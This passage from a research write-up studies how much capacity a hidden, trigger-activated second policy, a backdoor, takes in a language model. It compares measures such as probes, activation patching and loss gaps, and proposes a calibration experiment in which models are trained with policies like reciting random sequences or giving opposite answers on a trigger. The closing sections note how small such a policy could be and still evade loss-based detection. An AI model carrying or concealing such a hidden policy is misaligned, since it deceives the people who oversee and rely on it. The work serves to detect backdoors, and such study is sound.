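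| Lesions and activation patching | Parts that affect a behavior | Yes | No | Backup routes and unnatural activity mislead |
| Probes | Information that a classifier can read | Yes | No | The network may not use the information |
| Weight masks and smallest circuits | Weights sufficient for a behavior | Yes | No | Count depends on the required performance |
| Smallest trained update | New information a behavior needs | Yes | No | Omits the existing machinery it uses |
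| Loss gap | Net cost to the main behavior | No | Yes | Needs matched clean models and many runs |
| Equivalent parameters | The same cost, in parameters | No | Yes | Depends on the fitted curve |
| Effective parameters per task | Share of the network that serves each task | Yes | Yes | Needs models of many sizes |
| Capacity per feature | Dimensions available to each feature | Yes | Only crowding | Needs known features |
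| Stored bits | Memorized information | Yes | No | Doesn't measure reused skills |

CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance can also use clean inputs alone to compare a model before and after training, but this comparison shows side effects of the second policy rather than the policy itself. Only three measures need no triggered inputs, and each requires another version of the model or a set of matched models, so someone with a single finished model and no trigger can't compute any of them.

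### A calibration experiment

Nobody has tested these measures together against second policies of known size. One way to do this is to train matched models that differ only in the second policy, then check which measures predict the loss gap. The experiment should vary shared, contested and exclusive capacity separately.

| Second policy | What it mainly tests | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Recite random sequences when given their keys | Exclusive capacity | Number of sequences |
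| Answer in another language that the model knows | Shared capacity | Number of languages the trigger can select |
| Give opposite answers to ordinary questions | Contested capacity | How closely triggered inputs resemble clean ones |

The random sequences give an exact scale. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities contains 704 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 160 million parameters can store about 576 million bits. If each stored bit displaces capacity that the main behavior would have used, the refitted scaling curve predicts these gaps:

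| Share of the model's capacity | Random sequences | Predicted loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 820 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 8,200 | 0.0024 |
| 10% | 82,000 | 0.025 |

After training, the researchers should measure how many bits the model has actually stored, since it may not have learned every sequence.

With a standard deviation of 0.008 between runs, ten models of each kind would easily be enough to detect the largest of these policies. Detecting the middle one at two standard errors would take about 92 models of each kind, though longer training might reduce that number considerably. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which show how much clean models differ. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests averaging each run's last few checkpoints before measuring the variation between seeds, which removes some short-term fluctuation.

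Each model with a hidden policy needs three controls: a clean model trained on the same ordinary text, a model trained on the triggers paired with normal answers, and a model trained to perform a harmless conditional behavior of the same size, such as reciting random product codes after an openly documented keyword. A measure that gives the harmless and hidden policies the same score may still be a good measure of capacity.

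The researchers would compute every measure twice, once with triggered inputs and once without, before learning which model is which. They would then calculate each measure's rank correlation with the loss gap and, separately, with the number of stored bits. Each measure should also predict results for a kind of policy that was not used to choose its settings. The three-weight network suggests that Fisher overlap would predict poorly when only the target answers vary. Counts of exclusive weights might predict results well for the random sequences but fail to predict the loss gap from contradictory answers.

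### Spare capacity and small gaps

A network with spare capacity could hold a second policy without getting measurably worse at its main behavior. Huang and colleagues give a reason to expect this in large models, where a rare task can gain features without displacing those of common tasks. The loss gap would then be close to zero whatever the second policy did, and the experiment would seem uninformative about large models.

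A small gap still limits the net harm that the second policy does to the main behavior. If enough runs show that the gap in a model with 1 billion parameters is at most 0.001, that harm is no greater than the harm from removing 8 million parameters. This would constrain theories in which hiding a policy makes a model noticeably less capable. But the second policy could still have exclusive use of otherwise idle parts of the network, and some benefit of the extra training could cancel out harm that the gap would otherwise show.

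The loss added by a hidden policy is easier to measure in smaller models. On the refitted curve, a policy that takes n parameters from the main behavior raises the loss by about αA·n·N^(−α−1), so the same policy raises it about 22 times as much in a model ten times smaller. Researchers could train the same pair of policies at several sizes and test whether the increase grows as spare capacity disappears. Removing the fourth weight and retraining, which gives the three-weight network, raises the excess loss on each task from 0 to ½. A small model might implement the policies differently from a large one, so the trend across sizes would be more informative than any single result.

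The bound on how much capacity a second policy takes also puts only a loose limit on what that policy could do. Eight million parameters can store about 29 million bits, while the 13-number update that improved Qwen's answers to math problems contained 208 bits. A second policy that relies on abilities the model already has could therefore be more than 100,000 times smaller than the largest one this bound allows.
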